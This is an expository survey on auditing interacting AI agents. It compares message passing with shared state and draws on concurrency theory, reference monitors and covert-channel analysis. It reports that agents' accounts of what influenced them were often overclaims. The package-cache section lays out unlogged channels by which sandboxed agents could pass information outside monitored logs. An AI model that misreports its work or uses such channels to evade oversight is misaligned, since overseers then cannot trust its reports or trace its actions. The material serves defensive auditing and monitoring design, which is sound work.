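# Message Passing and Shared State in the Auditing of Interacting AI Agents

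## The two ways of connecting agents, and what an audit needs

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads its instructions, takes an action such as searching the web or editing a file, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Developers often put several agents on one task, so that one collects data, another checks it and a third writes it up. These agents have to share information, and there are two basic ways to do it. They can send each other messages, or they can read and write a common store, such as a folder of files or a notepad.

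The choice between message passing and shared state affects speed, cost, ease of programming, and how well people can find out afterwards what happened. When a group of agents publishes a wrong number or deletes the wrong records, somebody has to work out which agent started the error and which others had information about it. Auditing a group of agents means using records to find out what they did, in what order, which agents influenced others, and whether they followed the rules.

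Parallel computing, the study of programs whose parts run at the same time, has dealt with the same choice for about fifty years, and most of the vocabulary comes from there. Each running part is called a process, and an agent is one process among several, though an unusual one.

### Shared memory and message passing

Under shared memory, processes read and write the same variables. One process can affect another's behavior by changing a value that the other later reads, without either addressing the other. Agha (1985), in *Actors*, a doctoral thesis on message-passing computation, objected that a process cannot tell from the variable alone whether another has written the result it needs, so programmers have to agree on a protocol in advance. He also objected that nothing protects the data from improper changes. A related hazard is the race, in which the program does not fix the order of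 two interactions and the outcome can depend on which comes first. With AI agents, the usual term is shared state, which covers any store that several agents read and write, such as memory, a file tree or a database.

Under message passing, each process keeps its memory to itself, and a sender hands data to a receiver through a channel or a mailbox. *EffGen* (2026), which presents a framework for agents built on small language models, gives the two definitions side by side. Shared state grows by updates:

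*S*ₜ₊₁ = *S*ₜ ∪ {updates from *A*ᵢ at time *t*}

A message from one agent to another is a record with five fields:

*m* = (sender, receiver, content, timestamp, type)

These two lines show much of the auditing problem. A message includes the names of its sender and receiver. An update to shared state comes from some agent *A*ᵢ, but the resulting state may not record which agent made the update, and the formula does not include the agents that read the state.

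### Synchronous channels and mailboxes

Message passing comes in two main kinds, which differ in whether the sender waits for the receiver.

In synchronous message passing, whichever process is ready first waits for the other, and the sending and receiving then happen together as one event. *Communicating Sequential Processes* (Hoare, 1978) introduced a notation for this, known as CSP. The paper describes the common store as a widely adopted method that can create severe problems for anyone trying to write correct programs, and CSP does not allow processes to communicate by updating global variables. Instead, the sender names the process that will receive its output, the receiver names the process that will supply its input, and the value passes between them without a buffer. For example, if a process X sends the pair (3*a* + *b*, 13) to a process DIV, and DIV takes a pair (*x*, *y*) as input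 from X, the combined effect is a single assignment of the two values to *x* and *y*. Because processes wait for each other, there is a risk of deadlock, in which a group of processes wait for partners that never become ready.

Hoare's processes name each other directly. He mentioned ports joined by channels as an attractive alternative with the same meaning, and the programming language occam uses such channels. *Communicating processes and occam* explains that each channel runs one way between two components, that parallel components may not share access to variables, and that the compiler checks these rules. An auditor can therefore find every path by which one component may influence another by reading the occam program's text, but few systems of AI agents allow anything similar.

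The asynchronous kind is older. Hewitt, Bishop and Steiger (1973), in *A Universal Modular ACTOR Formalism for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed building AI programs entirely out of "actors", whose only behaviour is sending messages to other actors. Each actor has a scheduler that determines when it acts on a message, so sending a message and acting on it are separate events. In Agha's more detailed version, every actor has a mail address and a mail queue, commonly called a "mailbox". The sender posts a message and carries on working, the mail system holds the message and eventually delivers it, and the receiving actor takes messages from its queue in order of arrival.

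Two details of Agha's account are important for auditing. He assumed that nobody can predict the order in which messages from different senders will arrive. He also guaranteed only delivery, so an actor may ignore a message it has received or leave it waiting indefinitely. His diagrams label each actor with its pending communications, which are the messages it has received but not yet processed.

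The actor model also allows the network itself to change during a run. Karmani and Agha note in *Actors* that actors can create new actors. Actors can also pass mail addresses on to each other. Hoare's 1978 language is static by comparison, because the program text sets an upper limit on the number of processes. Agent systems in which one agent starts others as needed are closer to actors in this respect, and nobody can draw a full map of them beforehand.

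Hewitt and his co-authors also considered oversight, and in their design every actor can have monitors that inspect each message sent to it. Such a monitor is a mediation point, meaning a component that every interaction must pass through and that can log or refuse the interaction. Message passing offers a natural place for one. A shared store can also have one, but only if the agents reach the store through a server and cannot open the files directly.

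### The same designs with language models

*Context Engineering 2.0* (Hua, Ye and colleagues, 2025) lists three common ways agents within one system share what they know. One agent's text can go straight into the next agent's prompt. Agents can exchange structured messages with fixed fields. They can also leave information in a shared memory and check it later.

These patterns map fairly well onto the older designs. In a handoff, one agent finishes its part and passes the task and its notes to another, which starts with those notes in its prompt. This is closest to a synchronous channel, because sending and receiving happen at almost the same time. A direct message to a busy agent works like a message in the actor model, waiting in a queue until the agent's next turn. A scratchpad is a file or notepad that any agent may edit, which makes it a shared variable containing prose.

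A blackboard is a more organised shared store, through which specialist agents build on each other's entries. The idea is much older than language models, and Nii (1986) had already traced its history in *The Blackboard Model of Problem Solving and the Evolution of Blackboard Architectures*. The NASA-hosted report *Design and Analysis Tools for Concurrent Blackboard Systems* quotes her description of agents who gather around a board, look at what is on it, think, and write up their conclusions. *ARIADNE* (2026), which applies a blackboard to program generation, distinguishes it from simple shared memory because it accumulates hypotheses, constraints and partial results as a basis for later reasoning. Hua and colleagues describe recent versions that divide the board by topic or task, with each agent watching only the segments relevant to its expertise.

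Other features of CSP do not carry over to language-model agents. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that most process algebras, the family of formal languages that includes CSP, assume deterministic processes, and language models are not deterministic. Agents also exchange ordinary sentences without formal types, and the meaning can drift over several rounds without an obvious error in any single step. In Hoare's language, a process can reject input that does not match the pattern it asked for, but such a check cannot catch a well-formed sentence that is misleading. Even with a perfect record of who sent what to whom, an auditor therefore still has to read many of the messages.

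### Designs in between

Message passing and shared state can overlap. In a group chat that every agent can read, for example, each contribution is a message with an author, but the chat as a whole is a shared store that agents only append to. *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (2025) describes a system built this way. Its agents have no direct contact and no memory modules of their own. They post all their messages to a blackboard, and a control unit, itself a language model, picks which agents act next based on the board's contents.

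Tuple spaces are an older mixture of message passing and shared state. *Generative Communication in Linda* (Gelernter, 1985) introduced them as a fourth model of concurrent programming, alongside shared variables, message passing and remote operations. A tuple is a short named list of values. In the language Linda, a process uses *out* to put a tuple into a common space, *in* to withdraw a matching tuple, waiting if there is none, and *read* to copy a tuple's values without removing it. The sender and receiver do not know each other's identity, and the sender may finish running before the receiver starts. Carriero and Gelernter (1989), in *Linda in Context*, count this as a strength, because a programmer can write the producer of some data without thinking about its consumers. It is a weakness for an audit, because nothing in the space identifies a tuple's author unless the programmer puts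 a name into the tuple, and *read* leaves no trace in the space, whereas *in* at least removes the tuple.

Publish-subscribe systems add a looser form of addressing. An agent publishes an item under a heading, and the system notifies every agent subscribed to that heading. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives code for a blackboard that combines this with shared state. Every entry has a value, an author, a timestamp and a confidence score, and the board keeps a list of subscribers. A log of the board's notifications would come close to a log of messages.

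An audit therefore depends less on the label given to a design than on a few of its properties: whether each item carries its author's name, whether it survives later changes, and whether reading it leaves a record. The label can also mislead because agents that officially communicate by messages often share a disk, a cache or a memory service as well. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied agents that had not been told about each other, and found that they succeeded jointly only through the store they shared. They concluded that state shared between agents is a communication channel, which developers should separate, divide into namespaces and log. Such a channel is unplanned if the designers did not intend it, and they may not be logging it.

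### Logging, monitoring and reasoning

Auditing consists of three tasks, and a design that makes one of them easy does not necessarily help with the others.

Logging should produce a record that identifies the agent behind each entry and includes every interaction, which is much easier if there is a mediation point. In *Auditing Emergent LLM-Agent Collaboration through Cooperation-Obligation Coupling*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that even records of messages, tool calls and provenance (the history of where a piece of data came from) do not jointly represent what work is left, who is responsible for it, and what evidence justified each change in its status. In their runs with real language models, an auditor that tracked these obligations improved the quality of the agents' work by 26.4 percentage points over passive observation of the full state. This supports recording responsibilities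 explicitly, whether agents use messages or shared stores.

Monitoring takes place during the run, when it is still possible to intervene. Its main constraint is the compute needed to check every agent's every output with another language model. *BRA-Audit* (2026) treats the run as a growing graph, with outputs as nodes and information flows as edges, and directs a limited amount of inspection to the points where it most reduces the exposure of the rest of the system. It used 17.2% to 40.6% fewer tokens, the units of text that models process, than heavier safeguards. Such a method needs to know the edges during the run. Under message passing, the sender and receiver fields immediately provide candidate edges, but with a shared file, someone first has to establish who read what.

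Reasoning means working out what happened in a run, or what could have happened. What could have happened matters even after a run that went well, because a race condition can produce a different result next time. An auditor therefore needs to know the order of events and which orders the design permits. Timestamps alone are often a poor guide to the order of events in a distributed system.

### Writing, reading and using

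Much confusion about what a log proves comes from conflating three kinds of evidence. A write record shows that an agent produced an item. A read record shows that another agent received it. Evidence of use shows that the item affected what the receiving agent did. One agent influences another through an item only if all three happen, but most systems record only the writing.

*S-Bus* (Khan, 2026) gives an example of the harm that missing read records can do. Four agents work on a bug in Django, a web framework, and each has its own section of a shared store. Two of them read version 3 of a common database description, which specifies PostgreSQL. A third agent then changes the description to SQLite, making it version 4. The first two then save work based on version 3. Their output is internally consistent but describes the wrong database, and the system raises no error.

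Khan's remedy is a server in front of the store that logs every item each agent fetches, with its version number. When an agent tries to save work based on an outdated version, the server rejects the save, and the agent has to read again. The agents need no changes. Shared state can therefore have both a read record and a mediation point, but the server that provides them has to be built.

The same work shows that a record of what an agent read doesn't reliably show what it used. In tests with GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, the fetches logged during a single step covered only 26.1% of the shared items that the agents referred to in that step. When Khan counted everything an agent had fetched since its session began, coverage rose to 99.8%. But those references were the agents' own reports of what they had used, and the reports were unreliable. A language-model judge rated 32% of them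 as overclaims, and a human annotator rated 49% as overclaims. Newer models may report more accurately, but an agent's account of what influenced it is still weak evidence. A better test is to rerun the step without the item, preferably several times because a language model can give different answers to the same input, and see whether the output changes.

An agent can also use another agent's output that was not meant as communication. If it picks up a number from a cache, for example, the number influences it whether or not anyone intended to tell it something. Abrahamsson and colleagues list distinguishing such use from intentional communication among the tasks for future work.

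### An example: the wrong revenue figure

Three agents prepare a summary of a company's accounts. The Collector reports revenue of 4.2 million. The Checker notices that two digits are swapped and corrects the figure to 2.4 million. The Writer then publishes a summary that gives 4.2 million. An auditor wants to know who wrote the error, whether the Writer saw the correction, and the order of events.

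The answers depend on what the system records by default. We assume that a plain shared file leaves no record except the file itself, and that both kinds of message passing log one line per message, much like the history that EffGen's message bus keeps. These assumptions favor message passing, since neither CSP nor the actor model includes a log, and an auditor of the shared file would ask for a log first.

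| | Plain shared file | Synchronous channel | Mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote 4.2 million? | Unknown, because the correction replaced it | The Collector | The Collector |
| Did the Writer see the correction? | Unknown | Its process received it if there is a log line, and did not if there is none | It reached the mailbox, but may still be unread |
| In what order? | Only the time of the last change | The Writer's receipts and its publication, in sequence | Arrivals, but not when the Writer handled each message |

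**The shared file.** When the auditor opens the file, it contains 2.4 million, with no trace of the wrong figure or who wrote it. The file system may store an owner and the time of the last change, but the owner's name doesn't help if all three agents run under one user account. There are at least two possible explanations for the published error. The Writer may have read the file before the Checker corrected it, which is a race and not any one agent's mistake. Or it may have read the corrected file and published the old figure anyway, perhaps because 4.2 million was still in its context from an earlier step. Making the Writer wait for the Checker would fix a race, but it wouldn't help if the Writer ignores corrections. A file that keeps all its versions, with authors, would show that the Collector wrote the wrong figure, but not which version the Writer read.

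**The synchronous channel.** Suppose the Collector sends its figure to the Writer and then to the Checker, the Checker sends its correction to the Writer, and the Writer publishes, all through logged synchronous channels. Each line in the log then records that a message was sent and received at the same moment. If the Writer's lines run "4.2 received, 2.4 received, 4.2 published", its process had the correction in time. If they run "4.2 received, 4.2 published" and the Checker is still waiting to send, the correction came too late. An auditor can therefore tell apart two cases that looked the same in the file. The log still doesn't show whether the correction reached the language model, because the program that runs the Writer may accept a message and then drop it from the text it gives the model, for instance to save space.

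**The mailbox.** With the same routes, the log shows that the Collector sent 4.2 million, that the Checker sent 2.4 million, and that both messages reached the Writer's mailbox. It doesn't show whether the Writer read the correction before finishing its summary, because the message may still have been in the queue. Only another log entry, written when the Writer takes a message out of the queue, would show that. Messages can also arrive out of order. If the Collector's message to the Writer is slow, the Checker may receive the figure, correct it and get its correction to the Writer first. The Writer then handles 2.4 million before 4.2 million, mistakes the later arrival for the newer figure, and publishes the error. This can't happen with synchronous channels, because the Collector cannot send the figure to the Checker until the Writer has received it, so the correction always comes second.

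Transcripts, which record each agent's inputs, reasoning, tool calls and outputs, can fill many of these gaps. If the Writer opened the shared file with a tool call, its transcript contains the text that the call returned, so the auditor can see what the Writer read even though the file keeps no record of reads. But the auditor needs the transcripts of all three agents, and their clocks must agree closely enough to line up the entries. A script that isn't an agent can also change the file, and it has no transcript. If the Writer's transcript has the corrected figure of 2.4 million in its input but 4.2 million in its output, the auditor knows that the correction arrived but not why the output still has the old figure.

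## Theory: each design can imitate the other, but an observer does not see the same things

A programmer who has only messages can build a shared store out of them, and a programmer who has only shared memory can build mailboxes. The choice can still matter for auditing, because these equivalence results are about what programs compute, and an auditor also depends on what an outsider can see.

### The duality of messages and locks

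The best-known argument that the two designs are equivalent comes from *On the Duality of Operating System Structures* (Lauer and Needham, 1978), which sorts operating systems into two rough types. A message-oriented system has a small, fairly fixed number of large processes, which send each other messages over explicit channels and share little memory. A procedure-oriented system has many small processes that are created and deleted quickly and cooperate through shared data held in "monitors". A monitor here is a module of data and procedures with a lock that admits one process at a time, not a tool for watching agents.

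Lauer and Needham argued that the two types are duals, meaning that a programmer can translate a program from one to the other by swapping each construct for its counterpart:

| Message-oriented system | Procedure-oriented system |
|---|---|
| Process that manages a resource | Monitor |
| Message channel | Name of a procedure in another module |
| Message port, a queue for one kind of request | Name of an entry procedure of the monitor |
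| Send a message and wait for the reply | Ordinary procedure call |
| Send a message and collect the reply later | Start a new process (FORK) and collect its result later (JOIN) |
| Send a reply | Return from the procedure |
| Main loop that takes one request at a time | The monitor's lock |
| Branch of the loop for one kind of request | Body of an entry procedure |
| Wait only for certain kinds of message | Wait on a condition variable until another process signals |

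In a message-oriented system, for example, a process in charge of a printer takes requests from its queue one by one. In the dual system, a monitor holds the printer's data, and other processes call its procedures, waiting at the lock if another process is inside. The logic is the same, except that processes queue instead of messages. Lauer and Needham argued that even the waiting times are the same if both systems use the same scheduling, so the choice should depend on the machine and not on the application.

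Lauer and Needham argued informally and had one real case to support them. Engineers of the CAP computer at Cambridge found that their message system had a high overhead, so they turned a process that managed file names into a procedure inside each process, and hardly had to change the program's text. Lauer and Needham limited the claim to programs in a strict style, and compared their two models to frictionless surfaces in physics. The translation may be contrived or make no sense for a system that departs far from that style.

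The strict style matters for auditing because it allows processes to reach shared data only through a monitor's procedures. The dual of a message queue is therefore a guarded store, and a folder that any agent can open and edit directly has no counterpart in the table. The duality is a reason to treat a guarded store, but not an open folder, as the equal of message passing.

### A shared register built from messages

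In *Sharing Memory Robustly in Message-Passing Systems*, Attiya, Bar-Noy and Dolev (1995) simulated shared memory on a network where machines can fail. They built it from registers, which are shared variables that one process writes and every process can read. Each register must behave like a variable in a single computer's memory, so a read must return the value of the latest completed write or of one still in progress. Once a read has returned a new value, no later read may return an older one.

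Each of the *n* machines keeps a copy of the value and a numeric label that increases with every write. Messages can arrive late or out of order, and a machine can stop without warning. A process that waited for all *n* replies might therefore wait forever, so every step waits for replies from a majority.

To write:

1. The writer adds 1 to the label and sends the new value and label to every machine.
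2. Each machine that receives them keeps them if the label is higher than its own, and sends an acknowledgment.
3. The write is finished when a majority of the machines have acknowledged it.

To read:

1. The reader asks every machine for its latest value and label, and waits for replies from a majority.
2. It picks the value with the highest label.
3. It sends this value and label to every machine, waits for a majority to acknowledge them, and only then returns the value.

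This works because any two majorities overlap. With five machines, a finished write has reached at least three, and a later read gets replies from at least three, so at least one reply contains the new value. The last step of the read prevents a later read from returning an older value. Suppose a write with label 8 has reached only one machine, and a reader gets a reply from that machine and returns the new value. A second reader that starts afterwards might get replies from three other machines, which all still have label 7. It would then return the older value, unless the first reader had already passed label 8 on to a majority.

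With *n* machines, a write takes at most 2*n* messages and a read at most 4*n*, or 10 and 20 with five machines. The construction works as long as a majority of the machines are running and connected. A machine that loses contact with the majority cannot finish a read or write, but it never returns a wrong value.

### A mailbox built from shared memory

Building message passing from shared memory is simpler. The programmer puts a list in shared memory and protects it with a lock. To send a message, a process takes the lock, adds the message to the end of the list, wakes the receiver if it is waiting, and releases the lock. To receive one, a process takes the lock and removes the oldest message. If the list is empty, it releases the lock and sleeps until a sender wakes it. Safari Books Online's *Duality of system structures*, a textbook section, gives a similar example, a buffer that can be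 implemented as either a monitor or a managing process. It adds that the duality holds only if the system offers suitable operations for process management and interprocess communication.

For a team of AI agents, such a mailbox could be an "inbox" folder for each agent, where the others save files. This works as long as every agent follows the rules. But an agent with access to the folders can also open, edit or delete a file meant for another agent, and none of these actions is a send or a receive. The sender's name is also whatever the agent that saved the file wrote.

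### What a simulation preserves

Message passing and shared state can each simulate the other, given a strict programming style or a working majority. It doesn't follow that an audit, which is about what the system did, would work equally well with either, because a simulation can do the same thing as the original without showing an observer the same things.

A good simulation preserves results. The usual standard is linearizability, which requires every operation to appear to happen at a single instant between its start and its finish. Attiya, Enea and Welch (2021), in *Blunting an Adversary Against Randomized Concurrent Programs with Linearizable Implementations*, note that a program has the same set of possible outcomes with linearizable objects as with the ideal objects they imitate. So if an ideal store can never return a withdrawn figure in any run of the program, a linearizable imitation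 can't either.

But the probabilities of those outcomes can change. In one of their examples, processes 0 and 1 each write their own number to a register *R*. Process 1 then flips a coin and writes the result, 0 or 1, to another register. Process 2 reads *R* twice and then reads the coin. It loops forever if the first number it read equals the coin and the second is the other number. Otherwise it stops. With ideal registers, process 2 stops with a probability of at least 1/2, whatever order the steps take. Process 1 finishes its write to *R* before it flips the coin, so process 2 can read the two numbers in at most one order, and the coin equals the first of them half of the time. With registers built from messages, a read or write can still be unfinished when process 1 flips the coin. A scheduler that has access to the result can then deliver the remaining messages in whichever order makes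 process 2 loop, so the probability of stopping falls to 0.

Some security guarantees can fail in the same way. One is noninterference, which requires that the actions of high-clearance users have no effect on what low-clearance users see. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) gives a program that meets this requirement with an ideal shared stack. When the program uses a well-known real implementation of the stack instead, a scheduler can pause operations at chosen moments so that a low-clearance variable always ends up equal to a secret value. A stricter standard, strong linearizability, would preserve such guarantees, but *Impossibility of Strongly-Linearizable Message-Passing Objects via Simulation by Single-Writer Registers* (2021) proves that fault-tolerant registers built from messages cannot meet it.

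Both examples need a scheduler that watches coins or secrets and times its steps to match. Ordinary network delays don't do this, so the danger for most teams of agents is probably small. But if a developer has shown that two groups of agents cannot influence each other through an idealized store, that argument needs to be checked again for the real store.

A more practical problem is that formal equivalence covers only selected events. Attiya and Enea compare programs by the programs' own actions and leave out the steps inside the shared object, but an auditor's log may record exactly those steps. In the earlier example of agents preparing a revenue figure, a store that logs reads would have one line showing that the Writer read version 2 of the figure, 2.4 million. If the same store runs on five machines that exchange messages, a network log of this one read can contain 20 messages, and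 the auditor has to know the protocol to recognize them as a read. Some of them even carry the figure from the Writer's machine to the others, although the Writer did not send anyone a message. The reverse happens with an inbox folder, where a disk log contains file operations and the auditor has to work out which of them were messages. Both logs may contain all the information, but they record lower-level steps instead of the agents' reads and messages.

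A simulation can also lose the mediation point. In the message-based register, each operation needs replies from a majority of the machines, but the majority can vary, so no single machine is certain to take part in every operation. With five machines, an auditor needs full logs from at least three to be sure of catching every completed read and write. A store behind one server gives the agents the same service, and the auditor needs only that server's log.

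### Complete mediation

Computer security has had a precise version of this requirement since the 1970s. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, Anderson (1972) considered computers used simultaneously by people with different clearances, some of whom might be malicious. He proposed a "reference monitor" that checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, always run, and be small enough for people to analyze and test.

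In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) identified complete mediation as the central principle, which requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They noted that this depends on a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. The same applies to audit logs, which are of limited use if an agent can edit them, bypass them, or act under another agent's name.

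A central message system or a server in front of a shared store, such as Khan's, can serve as the mediation point. Either one can fill in the name of the agent making each request instead of trusting the agent to supply it. But mediation is complete only if the agents have no other route to each other, and neither design closes those other routes by itself.

Several systems from 2026 try to close them for AI agents. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy that is the only connection between a language model and its tools. The proxy runs as a separate process, so the agent cannot change its rules, and it chains its log entries together with hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that later edits are detectable. In *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), every route for changing the cloud infrastructure accepts only the broker's credentials, so an agent that finds another route cannot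 use it. This guarantee covers only changes, but an auditor tracing influence also needs to know what agents read.

*Kairos* (2026) places its monitor lower down, where data enter and leave the agent's isolated environment, because a monitor of tool calls records only the actions an agent declares. For example, it may record that an agent ran a script but not which files the script opened. However, whether an action is allowed often depends on where the data came from and what the agent was trying to do, which are harder to determine from the lower position. *Kairos* acknowledges that its monitor can only approximate the origin of data and that nobody can fully specify the intent in advance. An auditor would therefore benefit from keeping both low-level logs, which miss less, and high-level logs, which are easier to interpret, and linking their entries.

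### Channels that nobody planned

The other routes are hard to close because there are so many. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that every mechanism users share, especially one with shared variables, is a potential path for information between those users.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's service program and wants to be certain that the program cannot pass the data on to its owner. Blocking messages and access to files isn't enough. The program could encode information in the bill it sends, or in its use of the processor and disk, which measurably slows down other programs. If the system refuses to open a file that is already in use, the program could also signal by opening and closing files. Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would prevent all leaks, but Lampson considered this quite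 impractical, since the ban would have to cover even ordinary requests to the operating system, which can also leak. He also doubted that there was a rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system.

Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) made the search systematic, though it did not guarantee finding everything. The analyst draws a table whose rows are the attributes of each resource that more than one process can reach, such as a file's contents or whether it is locked, and whose columns are the operations that processes can perform. An R in a cell means that the operation references the attribute, so the attribute can affect the operation's result. An M means that the operation can modify the attribute. The analyst then adds indirect references. For example, if one operation sets an attribute based on a password file, the result of another operation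 that references the attribute may reveal something about the passwords.

Only a row with both an R and an M can represent a storage channel, in which one process changes a value and another detects the change. The channel is real only if both processes have access to the attribute, the sender can force the change, the receiver can detect it, and the two can coordinate their timing. Kemmerer also described timing channels, in which the sender affects how long the receiver has to wait.

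His worked example is a small file system, where he found two attributes that could serve as storage channels. One is the list of processes that have a file open for reading. A process that may only read the file can add itself to the list by opening the file. A process that may only write to the file can find out whether the list is empty by trying to lock the file, since the lock fails if any process is reading it. The first process can therefore pass information to the second without permission to write anything.

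An auditor needs a stricter test than Kemmerer's. He was looking for deliberate leaks between processes that were not allowed to communicate, so he dismissed any channel between processes that also had a legal channel. But if one agent influences another through a cache, that influence is missing from the message log even when the two may message each other freely. Only deliberate signals require coordinated timing, and an auditor also wants to know about accidental influence, such as when an agent installs another agent's faulty package.

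### A small matrix for a shared package cache

Suppose agents A and B work in separate sandboxes and send all their official messages through a logged channel. Both get software from a package cache, a server that keeps copies of packages so that the sandboxes don't have to download them twice. Either agent can install a package, upload one it has built, or list the available packages with their download counts. If a package is missing, the cache fetches it from a public index and keeps a copy. Installing a missing package or uploading a new one fails when the cache's disk is full.

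| Attribute of the cache | Install | Upload | List | What B can learn about A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of a package | R, M | M | | Anything A put into a package, including text |
| Whether a package is there | R, M | M | R | That A probably installed or uploaded it |
| Download count | M | | R | That A probably installed it |
| Free disk space | R, M | R, M | | That A probably stored something large |

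All four rows have both an R and an M, so each is a possible channel, and none appears in the log of official messages. The download count resembles Kemmerer's list of open files, because an action that looks like reading leaves something the other agent can see.

Some rows are more serious than others. A package can contain a whole report or a set of instructions, and B can act on it without any prior agreement with A. The other attributes carry about one bit at a time, which means little unless the agents have agreed on a code. Kemmerer advised estimating how many bits per second a channel can carry, then deciding whether to block it, add noise or ignore it.

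The developers' first defence would be to turn off uploads. A could still choose which public packages the cache stores, but it could not control their contents unless it could publish to the public index. Giving each agent its own cache would remove all four rows but require extra downloads, and two caches on one disk would still share the free space. The developers could also keep the shared cache and make it another recorded channel by logging every upload, installation and listing, with the agent's identity and a hash of the package.

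An analyst would most easily overlook the row for free disk space, since a description of the cache probably wouldn't mention it. Kemmerer warned that analyzing a plain-English description cannot uncover every channel, partly because real systems have finite resources that can run out, and he advised repeating the analysis on the program code. According to a recollection on Multicians, a website about the Multics operating system, any dynamically shared resource is a channel. Shared caches also matter in practice. In the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, investigators had to reconstruct what about 1,200 agents did through one.

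A log of official messages is therefore a complete record of the agents' interactions only if the agents are otherwise isolated from each other. In practice they usually share at least a processor, a disk or the server that runs the language model, so an auditor can claim at most that the log is complete except for interactions through a list of known shared resources. An unlogged channel also hides some of the order of events. If A uploads a package and B's next action depends on it, the upload happened before that action in Lamport's sense, meaning that the upload could have influenced the action. An auditor with only the message log would treat the two events as unrelated.

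## Theory: recovering order and checking rules from a record

A log of what a group of agents did usually does not fully determine the order of events. Several sequences may fit the same entries, and an auditor can be certain only of what is true in all of them. The number of possible sequences depends on how the agents interact and what the system records about each interaction.

### Traces

The simplest record is a single sequence of events. Later versions of CSP describe a process by its traces, the finite sequences of events it can perform. A synchronous exchange appears in a trace as one event, so nobody has to match a sending with a receipt.

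In the earlier example of the revenue figure, suppose the rule is that the Collector reports, the Checker then checks, and the Writer publishes last. The rule permits four traces, including the empty one:

⟨ ⟩, ⟨report⟩, ⟨report, check⟩, ⟨report, check, publish⟩

A run with the trace ⟨report, publish⟩ breaks the rule, and an auditor can find this out by comparing one log with the list. It takes more to show that a system always follows the rule, because every trace it can produce has to be on the list:

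traces(*system*) ⊆ traces(*rule*)

This relation is trace refinement. Programs called model checkers can test it for a system with a finite number of states. A language model can write almost anything, so the developer must assume it may attempt any action at any point, and rely on the surrounding program to block the wrong ones. Trace refinement does not show whether the system does its work. A system that never does anything passes, since its only trace is the empty one.

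A trace doesn't show which events depended on each other. It lists events one after another even if the agents worked independently, so an event may have caused the one listed after it or just happened to come first.

With mailboxes, messages from different senders can arrive in any order. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) describes how this can go wrong with AI agents. A Planner sends its plan to a human Reviewer and to an Executor, and an Orchestrator needs the Reviewer's critique before it handles the Executor's result. The Reviewer and the Executor work at the same time, so the result may arrive first. If it does, and the Orchestrator handles whichever message is available, the workflow can no longer finish as planned.

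### Happened-before

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, worked out what a record of messages does establish about order. An event *a* happened before an event *b*, or *a* → *b* for short, if one of these conditions holds:

1. *a* and *b* belong to the same process, and *a* comes first.
2. *a* is the sending of a message, and *b* is the receipt of that message.
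3. There is some event *c* such that *a* → *c* and *c* → *b*.

If neither *a* → *b* nor *b* → *a*, the two events are concurrent, and neither could have influenced the other through the recorded messages. Happened-before is therefore a partial order, which means it leaves some pairs of events unordered. Lamport later compared it to special relativity, in which observers can disagree about which of two events came first unless one could have affected the other.

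Timestamps can supplement this relation but can't replace it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for groups of agents, treats a timestamp *t* as an interval from *t* − ε to *t* + ε, where ε is the possible error of the clock. If ε is 50 milliseconds, two events with timestamps 80 milliseconds apart could have happened in either order, because their intervals overlap. Language-model steps often take seconds, so reasonably accurate clocks are enough to order many events. But an earlier timestamp doesn't prove that one event influenced another, and timestamps are sometimes missing, which was one of the difficulties in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident.

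An auditor can also use happened-before to test the log itself. *Cross-organisational Process Mining from Message Logs* (2026) derives an order of events from the messages that several organisations exchange, and treats a log as sound only if this order contains no cycles. Suppose the log shows that A sent a message to B after receiving one from B, but that B sent its message after receiving A's. Each message would then have to come before the other, so at least one entry must be wrong, regardless of the timestamps.

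The happened-before relation shows only that one event could have influenced another. If an agent receives a message and ignores it, the message still happened before everything the agent does next. In a group that exchanges many messages, the relation soon links nearly every early event to nearly every late one, so it doesn't help much on its own in finding the cause of an error. It is better at ruling out influence, provided that the log includes every channel.

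### Counting the orders that remain

A small example shows how much each kind of record narrows down what could have happened. Agent A has events *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, and agent B has events *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃, each in that order. A global state gives the number of events each agent has completed, so in state (1, 2) A has completed one and B has completed two. A state is consistent if it could have occurred in some order of events that fits the record.

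| What the record contains | Possible orders | Consistent global states |
|---|---|---|
| No interaction between A and B | 20 | 16 |
| An asynchronous message that A sends at *a*₂ and B receives at *b*₂ | 10 | 12 |
| A synchronous exchange in which *a*₂ and *b*₂ are one event | 4 | 8 |
| One shared log that fixes the position of every event | 1 | 7 |

If the record shows no interaction between the two agents, any order that keeps each agent's three events in sequence is possible. Choosing which three of the six positions belong to A determines the order, so there are 6! / (3! × 3!) = 20 possible orders. Each agent can have completed 0, 1, 2 or 3 events, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 possible global states.

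**An asynchronous message.** *a*₂ must come before *b*₂. Swapping the two agents' names turns every order with *a*₂ first into one with *b*₂ first, so 10 of the 20 orders remain. The message also rules out the four states in which B has received it but A hasn't sent it, (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 3), which leaves 12 states.

With a **synchronous exchange**, *a*₁ and *b*₁ now come before the exchange and *a*₃ and *b*₃ come after it, each pair in either order, which gives 2 × 2 = 4 orders. Each agent has completed 0 or 1 events before the exchange and 2 or 3 after it, so there are four possible states before and four after.

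If every event gets a position in a single shared log, only one order of events remains possible. The system passes through seven states, one before the first event and one after each of the six events.

The last case is shared state, because both agents add to the same store. So message passing doesn't always give an auditor the most information about order. In this example, a shared log gives more than either kind of message, and an ordinary message gives the least. But the log's order is reliable only if an event takes effect when the log accepts it. If the agents act first and report afterwards, the log records only the order of their reports.

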